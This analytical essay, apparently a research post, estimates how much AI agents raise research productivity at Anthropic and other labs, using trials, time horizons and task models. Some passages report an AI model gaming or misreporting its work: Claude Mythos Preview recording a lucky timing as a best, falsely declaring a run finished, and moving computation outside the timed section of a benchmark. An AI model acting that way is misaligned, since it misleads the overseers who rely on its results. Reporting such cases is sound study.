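Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. In a comment published with Kwa's post, Nate Rush accepts that 2x is plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, useful code has increased only about 2.5 times. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives 1.6x. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about whom the average covers.

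Evidence from outside Anthropic supports Rush's caution. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code rose 741% with interactive agents, an 8.4-fold increase that is almost the same as Anthropic's. Kwa's formula would convert that into a multiplier of 2.9x, but software releases rose by only 20%. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since each may now contain more. Anthropic's gains may be larger as well, because it has better models and has reorganized its work around them.

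One commenter who builds software with agents described a similar limit. The commenter's team can test more product ideas than before, but finds good ones about as often, because coming up with them is now the bottleneck. Anthropic reports having more new ideas and tools than it can pursue, and says that human code review has become a bottleneck. If researchers can't move enough time into the work that has become the bottleneck, they will gain less than predicted by a formula that assumes the best use of every hour.

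A modeler could reasonably use a labor multiplier between about 1.5x and about 3x for Anthropic in mid-2026. The low end is close to Rush's example, and the high end requires either that new code be nearly as useful as old code or that AI help noticeably with other work.

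## Whether the trial tasks resemble machine-learning research

In the estimate for Anthropic, Kwa assumes that researchers spent about half their time on code before AI. The developer trials didn't measure how AI affects the rest of their work, and the code that researchers write may differ from the code in the trials. Anyone applying a trial's result to an AI company therefore needs to know how its researchers spend their time.

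### What machine-learning researchers do

The eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 described their work as a loop in which a researcher forms a hypothesis, plans an experiment, writes the code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to try next. A strange result starts a smaller loop inside this one, because explaining it requires its own hypothesis and experiment.

The coding takes several forms. Prototype engineering produces the first working version of an experiment, sometimes from an empty notebook. Performance engineering improves something measurable about existing, usually mature code, such as its speed. Both involve debugging, and one interviewee expected to need about five rounds of it to implement a fairly complex training method. Researchers who work on large models also have to allocate computing power, submit jobs and watch for failures. One researcher carefully tracked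 training jobs in a spreadsheet, while people who ran small experiments barely mentioned this kind of work.

Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses matter a great deal, but their descriptions suggest that these take little time. All eight called engineering and debugging time-consuming. A shorter account by Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, includes three participants' estimates. One thought that 60% of their time would be automated if AI could implement well-defined experiments, such as replacing a model's attention mechanism with a sparser one. Another put debugging at about 70% of coding time, counting all work after the code first fails as debugging. The third thought such an implementation task would take only "hours or days in a multi-month project". These are guesses about different things, so they can't be averaged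 into a time budget.

Kwa's figure of one half is still a guess, and better figures are hard to get. METR asked respondents to its 2026 survey how they divided their working time, but did not analyze the answers in its report. Impossible time allocations were by far the most common fault it flagged, even though it flagged them only when a person's lowest figures added up to at least 150%. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings, which Epoch's researchers call quite subjective, do not measure how many hours each task takes.

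Test designers have instead tried to imitate the work. METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also from METR, included RE-Bench in a larger collection of tasks. It introduced the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours about two years later. Epoch AI objects that the tasks behind such figures leave out much of what makes research hard. Fine-tuning a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

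### Research code and the code in the 2025 trial

METR's early-2025 trial is the natural comparison because its participants were experts doing their own work. The table lists how machine-learning research differs from the trial's tasks and whether each difference should raise or lower AI's effect on productivity.

| Feature | METR's 2025 trial | Machine-learning research | AI should help |
|---|---|---|---|
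| Codebase | About ten years old, 1.1 million lines | Anything from a new notebook to a company's shared training code | More on prototypes, about the same on shared code |
| Familiarity | Five years on the project | High for a researcher's own experiments, low for borrowed methods or new hardware | More on unfamiliar work |
| Quality standards | Tests, documentation and style that satisfy other contributors | Looser about style, strict about whether a result is right | More on prototypes |
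| Checking an answer | Tests, then a reviewer | Immediate for speed, slow and ambiguous for a new method | Less on new methods |
| Failed attempt | Costs the developer's time | Can also cost days and a lot of computing power | Less on large runs |
| Life of the code | Years | Often only as long as the experiment | More on prototypes |

The evidence for the first row is mixed. Participants reported that AI did worse in large, complex codebases, and the 2022 trial, in which developers wrote a short new program, found a large speedup. But METR's repeat of the trial, which included smaller and newer projects, does not support the idea that developers gain more on them.

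Lower quality standards are a better reason to expect larger gains in research. In METR's review of AI solutions to tasks from the trial's projects, the common faults were missing tests, thin documentation and poor formatting. A researcher writing a script to use for a few days can ignore most of these faults, and has less reason to care about the added complexity that He and colleagues found in projects using Cursor. This evidence is indirect, since neither study timed anyone on throwaway research code.

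How familiarity affects the comparison with research is unclear. AI slowed the trial's developers more on work they knew well, and researchers know their own experiments very well. The time horizons, by contrast, assume little familiarity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't already know the project could finish in two hours. An AI system that matches such a newcomer may be of little help to an expert on the project.

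Two of Owen's interviewees added that researchers may need to know exactly how an experiment works to interpret it. One argued that writing something new yourself, and noticing each decision along the way, is part of good research. If so, researchers lose some of the time AI saves on the first version when they later have to work out a puzzling result. Balepur and colleagues saw the same problem on a small scale among students who had used an agent.

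Checking results looks like the part of research least favorable to AI. One interviewee asked what to conclude when an agent tests a new architecture and reports that it failed, since the idea may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. Another said the hardest bugs are those where the program throws no error but the results are mathematically wrong. Anthropic's examples of failures by Claude Mythos Preview include errors that made its results look better than they were. In one case, the model reported that a training run had finished because it mistook the target for the progress so far. In another, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky 7.473 microseconds as a new best when the stable median was about 7.58. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate the model's weaknesses, so they don't indicate how often such errors occur.

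Mistakes waste more time and computing power in larger runs. Suppose AI saves two hours in setting up a training run that takes three days, but raises the chance of spoiling it by three percentage points. The expected delay is 0.03 × 72, or about 2.2 hours, which cancels the saving. For a ten-minute test, the same added risk causes an expected delay of only 18 seconds. The researcher can do something else while a run repeats, so the delay isn't all lost labor, but the computing power used in the spoiled run is wasted.

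AI could also lower the risk. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* lists eliminating subtle bugs and designing better experiments among the possible gains. Using small, cheap runs only partly solves the problem, because some algorithms work at one scale and not at another.

### Carrying a result over to another mix of tasks

If a trial measured each kind of task separately, a modeler could reweight the results to fit a researcher's day. The calculation uses the share of time each kind of task took before AI:

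combined time ratio = sum of (share of old time × time ratio for that kind of task)

The old-task uplift is the inverse of the combined ratio. In this invented example, engineers using AI are 20% slower at changing mature code, 2.5 times as fast at writing short new programs, and 1.25 times as fast at diagnosing failed or odd results.

| Kind of task | Time ratio | Maintainer's share | Researcher's share |
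|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to mature code | 1.2 | 80% | 20% |
| New short programs | 0.4 | 10% | 40% |
| Diagnosing results | 0.8 | 10% | 40% |
| Combined time ratio | | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Old-task uplift | | 0.93x | 1.39x |

The same tool slows the maintainer down and speeds the researcher up, so an accurate trial on maintainers could still give the wrong direction of the effect for researchers. The calculation averages times rather than speeds because averaging speeds can mislead. With the same weights, the maintainer's three speeds average 1.04x, which looks like a gain even though the work now takes 8% longer.

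Suppose the trial had no tasks that involved diagnosing results. The time ratio for that work could be anywhere from 0.25, if AI is very good at it, to 1.5, if AI mostly misleads people. The maintainer's uplift would then be between 0.87x and 0.98x, still a slowdown, and the researcher's would be between 1x and 2x. A larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range, because it would also have no diagnosis tasks.

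Dropping the unmeasured work and rescaling the other shares to 100% requires assuming that AI helps with diagnosis exactly as much as it helps with the other work on average. The 1.5x this gives for the researcher depends on that assumption, so it should not be read as a finding.

Reweighting also requires the speedup for each kind of task to be the same in both settings. Debugging an open-source library often starts from a reproducible bug report, while debugging in research may start from a model that is slightly worse than expected for unknown reasons. Grouping them together repeats the mistake METR criticized in Anthropic's economy-wide estimate.

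### A 52-fold speedup of training code

Direct evidence exists for some kinds of machine-learning work. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model. The new model's task is to cut the program's running time as far as it can without changing the results enough to fail a set of tests. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

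| Model | Average speedup of the code |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.9x |

This is a large improvement in under a year, and on this task the models now far exceed what a skilled person does in a working day. But the 52x measures how much faster the program runs, not how much faster a researcher works. Dividing it by the human's 4x gives 13, which isn't a productivity multiple either, because nobody has reported how long a person would need to reach 52x. If every further fourfold gain took another four to eight hours, a person would need 11 to 23 hours in total, but later gains could just as well take far longer.

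Another task in the same suite asks the model to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic treats a 4x speedup on this task as equivalent to one hour of human work, 200x as eight hours and 300x as forty. The relationship is irregular, since going from one hour to eight multiplies the speed by 50, while going from eight to forty multiplies it by only 1.5. It also differs between tasks, as a 4x speedup on the previous task is treated as equivalent to most of a day of work.

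The size of the multiple also depends on how slow the starting code was. Anthropic warns that the 52x "should not be read as a real-world training speedup" and recommends comparing models with each other or with the skilled human instead. Expert engineers have already worked on the code behind a company's largest training runs, so it has much less room for speedup. If Claude had made those runs 52 times as fast, the saving in computing power would matter far more than any saving in staff time. By contrast, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

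The test also has nearly every feature that the feature table lists as favoring AI. The program is small, nobody has to maintain it, a failed attempt does little harm, and the score comes from timing the program. The scoring still needed care, because in some attempts Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded these attempts and had people check the highest scores.

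Performance engineering is one part of the work that Owen's interviewees described. If it took 10% of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the old-task uplift would be 1/0.9, or 1.11x. Most of the other tasks in Anthropic's suite resemble performance engineering. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card lists kernels, time-series forecasting, a compiler, two reinforcement-learning tasks and the training code, and none of these tasks requires the model to decide which experiment is worth running. Anthropic designed the suite to rule capabilities out. Failure would clearly show that a model could not speed up research much, but recent models pass nearly all of the suite, which does not establish whether they could.

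METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is closer to what a modeler needs because it measured people working with AI, but its 1.8x figure comes from the same narrow kind of work.

Anthropic has also described cases outside optimization. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. Claude tested one environment setting at a time and found in about two hours that a debugging flag was responsible. Anthropic says this would normally have taken a person two to three days. In an AI safety experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute to close 97% of the gap between a known floor and ceiling. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

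These cases resemble real research more than the optimization test does, and they suggest that AI can save a lot of time on diagnosis and experiments. However, the crash was obvious and reproducible, people chose the safety problem and wrote its scoring rubric, and the experiment's result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

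### The trials as evidence about research

The case for using the developer trials depends on how much of a researcher's day is spent on engineering. One of Owen's interviewees said that, whatever the job title, "most positions in AI nowadays are a combination of research and engineering". Much of that engineering is done in large shared codebases by people who know them well and rely on unwritten knowledge. METR's maintainers, some of whom worked on a machine-learning library, resemble those people more than an agent working alone on a small script under a time limit does.

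The 2025 trial also showed that developers and outside experts can badly misjudge AI's effect. Tests of AI by itself could not have revealed this. Researchers may judge the effect even less accurately than the developers did, since their work gives slower and less certain feedback.

However, the trials left out the work that differs most from software maintenance, such as choosing experiments, watching runs and interpreting results. Reweighting the tasks they did include cannot show how AI tools affect that work. The trials also fixed the list of tasks in advance, whereas a researcher's next task depends on the last result. If an agent can try ten variants overnight, the researcher will plan different experiments, and a comparison on the original list will not measure the benefit of that change.

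METR's measure of active working time also misses time that a project spends waiting for someone to act. If a training job crashes at 2 a.m. and an agent restarts it, instead of a person finding it at 8, that saves a few minutes of labor but six hours of project time. The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that gains of this kind matter most. It claims that AI can make the research loop much faster by implementing instructions, running experiments and fixing minor deployment problems, without inventing anything new in machine learning.

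The objections are stronger if the question is how much AI speeds up a researcher overall. A modeler can reasonably use the trials to estimate the effect on time spent on shared, long-lived code, and as a warning about self-reported gains. The trials don't justify applying 0.84x, or the later trial's 1.04x and 1.22x, to the whole job. For the rest of a researcher's work, a wide range is more appropriate, probably with most of its weight above 1x because current models do well on checkable experiments.

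AI companies could narrow that range. Owen suggested recording in detail how researchers spend their time, which would supply the weights. Five of the eight interviewees also wanted tests that measure how much AI tools help researchers, rather than what agents can do alone. Epoch AI proposes asking researchers how much AI helps them with each task on its list and sorting a company's internal usage logs by the same list. The self-reports would still need checking, which a company could do by randomizing access to a new model for the few tasks that take the most time.

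## Helping a person versus doing the work alone

In the developer trials, a person directs the AI and is responsible for the result. An AI company can also give agents whole tasks to complete alone, and a forecaster then needs to know how much research labor the agents supply by themselves. A trial of people using AI can't measure this, because the participants' time limits how much they produce.

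### A task model

Suppose AI helps with part of the work and only people can do the rest. If a project needs both parts in fixed proportions, then

output = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

Here b is the share of the old work that only people can do, s is the speedup on everything else, and output is measured relative to its level without AI. Output therefore rises by the old-task uplift. If b is one half, an assistant that does the other half 4 times as fast raises output to 1.6x, and one that does it instantly raises output to only 2x.

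The ceiling is higher if extra work of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of the other. It would be 4x if the elasticity of substitution between the two halves were 0.5 and researchers could rearrange their time freely. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity is 1, there is no ceiling.

Now suppose that AI can do every task in research, including choosing the experiments. The company's labor is then

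labor = H + N × q

Total labor is H + qN, where H is the number of researchers, N is the number of AI copies working alongside them, and q is one copy's productivity relative to one researcher's. With 100 researchers and 1,000 copies that are each half as productive, labor is 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600, or six times what the researchers supply alone. With 10,000 copies, it is 51 times. Only the available computing power limits the number of copies.

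In an intermediate case, people still have to do a share b of the work, and they move to that work as agents take over the rest. Output is then the smaller of two amounts:

- H + N × q, which is all the labor the company has
- H / b, which is how much research the staff can complete if they do nothing except their own share

The table gives output relative to 100 researchers without AI. Each copy is again half as productive as a researcher.

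| Share of work only people can do | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.5x | 2x | 2x |
| One tenth | 1.5x | 6x | 10x |
| None | 1.5x | 6x | 51x |

With 100 copies, output is 1.5x in every row, so a company that measured a gain of 1.5x could not tell from that alone whether it was close to a ceiling of 2x, far below a ceiling of 10x, or facing no ceiling.

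The larger numbers are optimistic, because copies are extra workers, and adding workers brings diminishing returns. At Greenblatt and Lifland's rough exponent of 0.7, six times the labor makes research only about 3.5 times as fast (6^0.7). The formula behind the larger numbers also assumes that the thousandth copy adds as much as the first.

### Errors in both directions

An AI tool can speed up a developer only slightly and still be able to do a large amount of work unattended. For example, a developer might need an hour to fix a bug by hand. An agent writes the fix in 5 minutes, but the developer spends 10 minutes describing the problem and 40 reading the result, so the job takes 55 minutes, a speedup of 1.09x. If the company already had bug reports, and tests good enough to replace the reading, it could set agents to work on a thousand such bugs overnight. A trial that timed developers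 working with the agent would measure 1.09x whether or not the company could do this.

METR's 2025 trial, which found a speed of 0.84x, is a partial real example. Most of its developers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of its capability estimates, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106. Working alone, the model could complete about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. That ability was of little use on the trial's projects, where the model's code failed the maintainers' standards, but someone who saw only the trial's result would not have guessed that the model had it.

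A large productivity gain also doesn't show that a tool can do research alone. A tool that instantly carried out any single step a researcher described, but couldn't choose the next step, might make researchers four times as productive. It would produce nothing without a researcher, so q would be zero. A company with 100 researchers would have the equivalent of 400. Buying chips to run 10,000 more copies of the tool wouldn't raise that number, so the company would have to hire more researchers to grow further.

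Running several agents at once makes assisted work more like unattended work, but a person still has to supervise the agents. Even a trial that logged overlapping hours correctly would only measure as many agents as one person can supervise.

### METR's November 2026 update

Most of the evidence on unattended work comes from tests in which an AI system attempts a task with no help. To estimate a system's time horizon, METR first works out how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the system's chance of success to that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a longer horizon can do harder tasks. The horizon is not how long the AI ran, according to a summary of a talk by Joel Becker on the conference site AI Engineer.

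In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, from about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

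The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, fits METR's earlier data. In January, METR estimated that horizons doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. The rate also seems robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the earlier analysis treating human times as uncertain instead of exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

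The length of any one horizon is less certain. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January task set, and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Cotra (2026), gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The interval is so wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks. METR's longer tasks are partly a response to that problem.

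Models do less well where judgment matters and feedback is slow. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the models' proposals for new AI evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing these evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, needs a way to recognize success quickly. Models are improving on judgment tasks too, but Matt Putz of METR expects the trend to remain hard to establish.

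### Unattended work inside AI companies

Companies have begun to publish how often AI agents complete the tasks employees assign them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). In the task model, this may mean that agents already do nearly all of the checks on training runs, while people still do most of the complex coding for inference.

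Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredit forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, to estimate each model's benchmark horizon at 80% success. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its employees' tasks and 41 times as long as Google's figure. Naam's longest estimate, 26.7 hours for the best model in September, is 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

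The gap is evidence that benchmark tasks are easier for AI than everyday research of the same length, but its size depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If a fifth of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as written, no system could do better than 80% at any length, and the horizon would shrink toward zero however capable the model was. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of around two hours at the usual 50% threshold, well below 27 hours but far above 12 minutes.

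A smaller test found a result in the same direction. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why a time horizon is not a labor multiplier

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, while labor is the amount of work done per unit of time, so raising the horizon from 1 hour to 27 does not multiply the system's labor by 27. Two systems could have the same eight-hour horizon even if one finishes such a task in ten minutes for $5 and the other takes three days and costs $5,000. Calculating labor requires the number of copies a company can run and the productivity of each, which the horizon does not measure.

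The 50% threshold also means that someone has to find out which attempts failed. If agents succeed half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, and each new attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, a company needs two attempts per success on average.

| Time to check one attempt | Human time per finished task | Saving compared with 8 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 16x |
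| 1 hour | 2 hours | 4x |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | None |

If the attempts are not independent, the gain is even smaller. An agent might always succeed at half of the eight-hour tasks and never at the others. With an hour of checking, a person then spends an average of 1 + ½ × 8 = 5 hours per task. The speedup is 1.6x instead of 4x, although the time horizon is the same in all of these cases.

Equal multiples of the time horizon also do not represent equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes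 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modeler who assigned a fixed gain in labor to every doubling of the horizon would treat quite different amounts of progress as the same.

Horizons are still useful in a labor model because they help estimate which tasks agents can take over, and so how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking.

### The cost of a 1% gain on the NanoGPT speedrun

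A better way to measure the work agents do alone is to compare what they and people achieve for the same money. METR (2026) made that comparison in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR (2026) had explained in an earlier note that such contests suit this purpose because the work resembles real AI research and the long history of contributions gives a rough idea of what progress costs when people do the work.

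METR estimated the cost of human labor in two ways. It interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours of work and shortened training by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind the recent records from the code and discussions, which gave 10 hours for each 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied the 10 hours by 1.58 to get about 16. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

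METR then started six AI agents from a March 2026 record with a training time of 85.56 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 on model use and experiments over five days. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their programs again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. For the two best models, METR also varied the assumed cost of human work.

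| Model | Speedup after checking | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The horizon is very sensitive to the human cost, which is the least certain number in the comparison. METR suspects that it is too low, because it leaves out earlier published research and time spent thinking. One contributor's interview notes mention about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year. Spread over that person's 18 records, it comes to 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. (The main text describes the same contributor's thinking time as only several days.)

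The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of them. These accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would help little with other models. Some changes, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish, only worked for the exact target.

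At $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8's total gain was worth about $3,750 of human labor. People had put an estimated $250,000 of labor into the contest, and METR concludes that unattended agents had little effect on its progress so far. That conclusion applies to mid-2026 models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. According to the November update, current public models match or outperform skilled people on most of its optimization tasks.

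The shape of the results matters for the task model regardless of the exact amounts. If an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it a hundred times does not produce a hundred times the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so further runs return to the same easy ones. In the formula, q falls as N rises. When agents' returns stop shrinking faster than people's, the two curves need not cross and the expenditure horizon no longer exists. METR writes that if this held across all frontier AI research, it would satisfy many definitions of automated research.

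METR compared people with agents working alone. People who used the same agents and discarded the agents' bad ideas might have done better than either, but METR did not test that combination.

### One model input or two

A model that keeps the two kinds of evidence apart could use

labor = H × u + N × q

where u is the labor multiplier for people using AI and q is the productivity of a copy working alone. Trials and surveys help to estimate u. Unattended tests such as the speedrun help to estimate q, and success rates by type of task indicate how much work only people can do. METR's cost comparison follows a similar division, since it treats agents alone and people with agents as separate curves that need separate experiments.

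Keeping two inputs risks counting some work twice. An employee who reports producing four times as much has probably included whatever agents finished overnight, which N × q also counts. Either the survey question has to exclude unattended work or the modeler has to leave out the N × q term.

Other writers treat rising speedups as a sign that full automation is near. The task model partly supports this view. If agents are plentiful and do their part of the work instantly, output is 1/b, so a 2x gain means half the work still needs people, 4x a quarter and 10x a tenth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was already speeding up research at the company. Responding in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that AI was better at research than expected and that full automation was therefore closer. Mowshowitz (2026),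 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and says that a naive extrapolation could put fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. Mowshowitz adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet a bottleneck.

The same 2x can have different causes. A tool that makes every task twice as fast also gives 2x, even if people are still needed for every task. A company with agents that could do everything but too few chips to run them would see only a small gain until it bought more chips. The work left to people may also be the hardest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set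 priorities and judge which results to pursue. Choosing what to work on may take few hours, but if AI could not do it, that step would limit everything else.

The case for separate inputs is stronger, because the speedup of assisted people does not determine how much work agents could do without them. A rising speedup is still evidence of progress toward automation, since better models tend to increase both. Companies would provide much better evidence if they also published the share of their research tasks that agents complete without human intervention and the time people spend checking the results.

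## From research labor to the pace of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, reported the survey estimate of about 4x but stated that the company's overall progress had not doubled. Both can be true because research needs computing power as well as working hours. The card estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x. In the Redwood Research essay that questioned the 4x estimate, Greenblatt thought about 5x would be enough.

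### What a true 4x would mean

Greenblatt interpreted the 4x figure as a labor multiplier and thought the true value was very unlikely to be that high. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that it was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If the 4x figure had been true, Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI automates coding would have fallen from four years to about 1.3 years, mainly because it would have meant that the models were already more capable than they seemed.

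To turn labor into pace, Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas formula:

R&D speedup = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labor is the labor multiplier, and compute is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. The exponents sum to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that staff working X times as fast, with X times the compute, would make research go X times as fast. With compute unchanged, a labor multiplier of 4 gives an R&D speedup of 4^0.55, or about 2.1x. The 2.83x that Kwa derived from Anthropic's code output gives 1.77x. Doubling the pace of research takes a labor multiplier of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x. Kwa guessed the same figure in July, and thought Anthropic could reach it in the next year or so.

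An R&D speedup is still not the same as faster progress overall. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and faster researchers do nothing to speed that up. Greenblatt credits about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so

overall speedup = ⅔ × R&D speedup + ⅓

A labor multiplier of 4 then makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and 2.83 makes it about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling overall progress requires a 2.5x R&D speedup, and so a labor multiplier of about 5.3. "Twice the pace" can therefore require a labor multiplier of 3.5 or 5.3, depending on whether it refers to R&D or to overall progress. The system card's statement about doubling concerned overall progress, so 5.3 is the relevant figure.

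### How much depends on the exponents

Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgment, not by fitting them to data. Greenblatt also finds exponents of 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and the reverse. The table uses all three pairs, with compute for experiments held fixed.

| Exponent on labor | R&D speedup at 2.83x labor | R&D speedup at 4x labor | Labor needed to double R&D | Labor needed to double overall progress |
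|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 1.5x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 2.1x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 2.6x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

If the exponent is 0.7, a true 4x productivity gain would already have more than doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress. If it is 0.3, the same gain would have made overall progress only about a third faster.

No version in the table comes close to the system card's 40x. For 40x labor to do no more than double overall progress, the exponent on labor would have to be about 0.25. At 0.55, 40x labor would speed up overall progress more than fivefold, although Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases below about 30x. Greenblatt's understanding is that the AI Futures Project's model needs about 8x labor to double progress. Anthropic may have had an unpublished model of research that was much more pessimistic than any outside forecaster's. Or it may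 not have thought of its survey number as a labor multiplier, in which case the 4x is weak evidence about pace in either direction.

Greenblatt also disputed the card's treatment of Mythos Preview's benchmark scores, which might have been above the earlier trend. Anthropic argued in the card that if AI had caused any such jump, it would have been the older models the company used while building Mythos Preview. Greenblatt thought this got the implication backward, since a more capable model should speed up research more than its predecessors did.

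### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Modelers can also estimate the labor multiplier from observed progress. If models are improving faster than they used to, a modeler can run the formula in reverse to calculate how much extra labor would explain the speedup. In November 2026, METR published an assessment that makes this calculation possible for Anthropic.

METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided office space, company equipment and access to internal tools. Lorica notes that METR still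 lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x.

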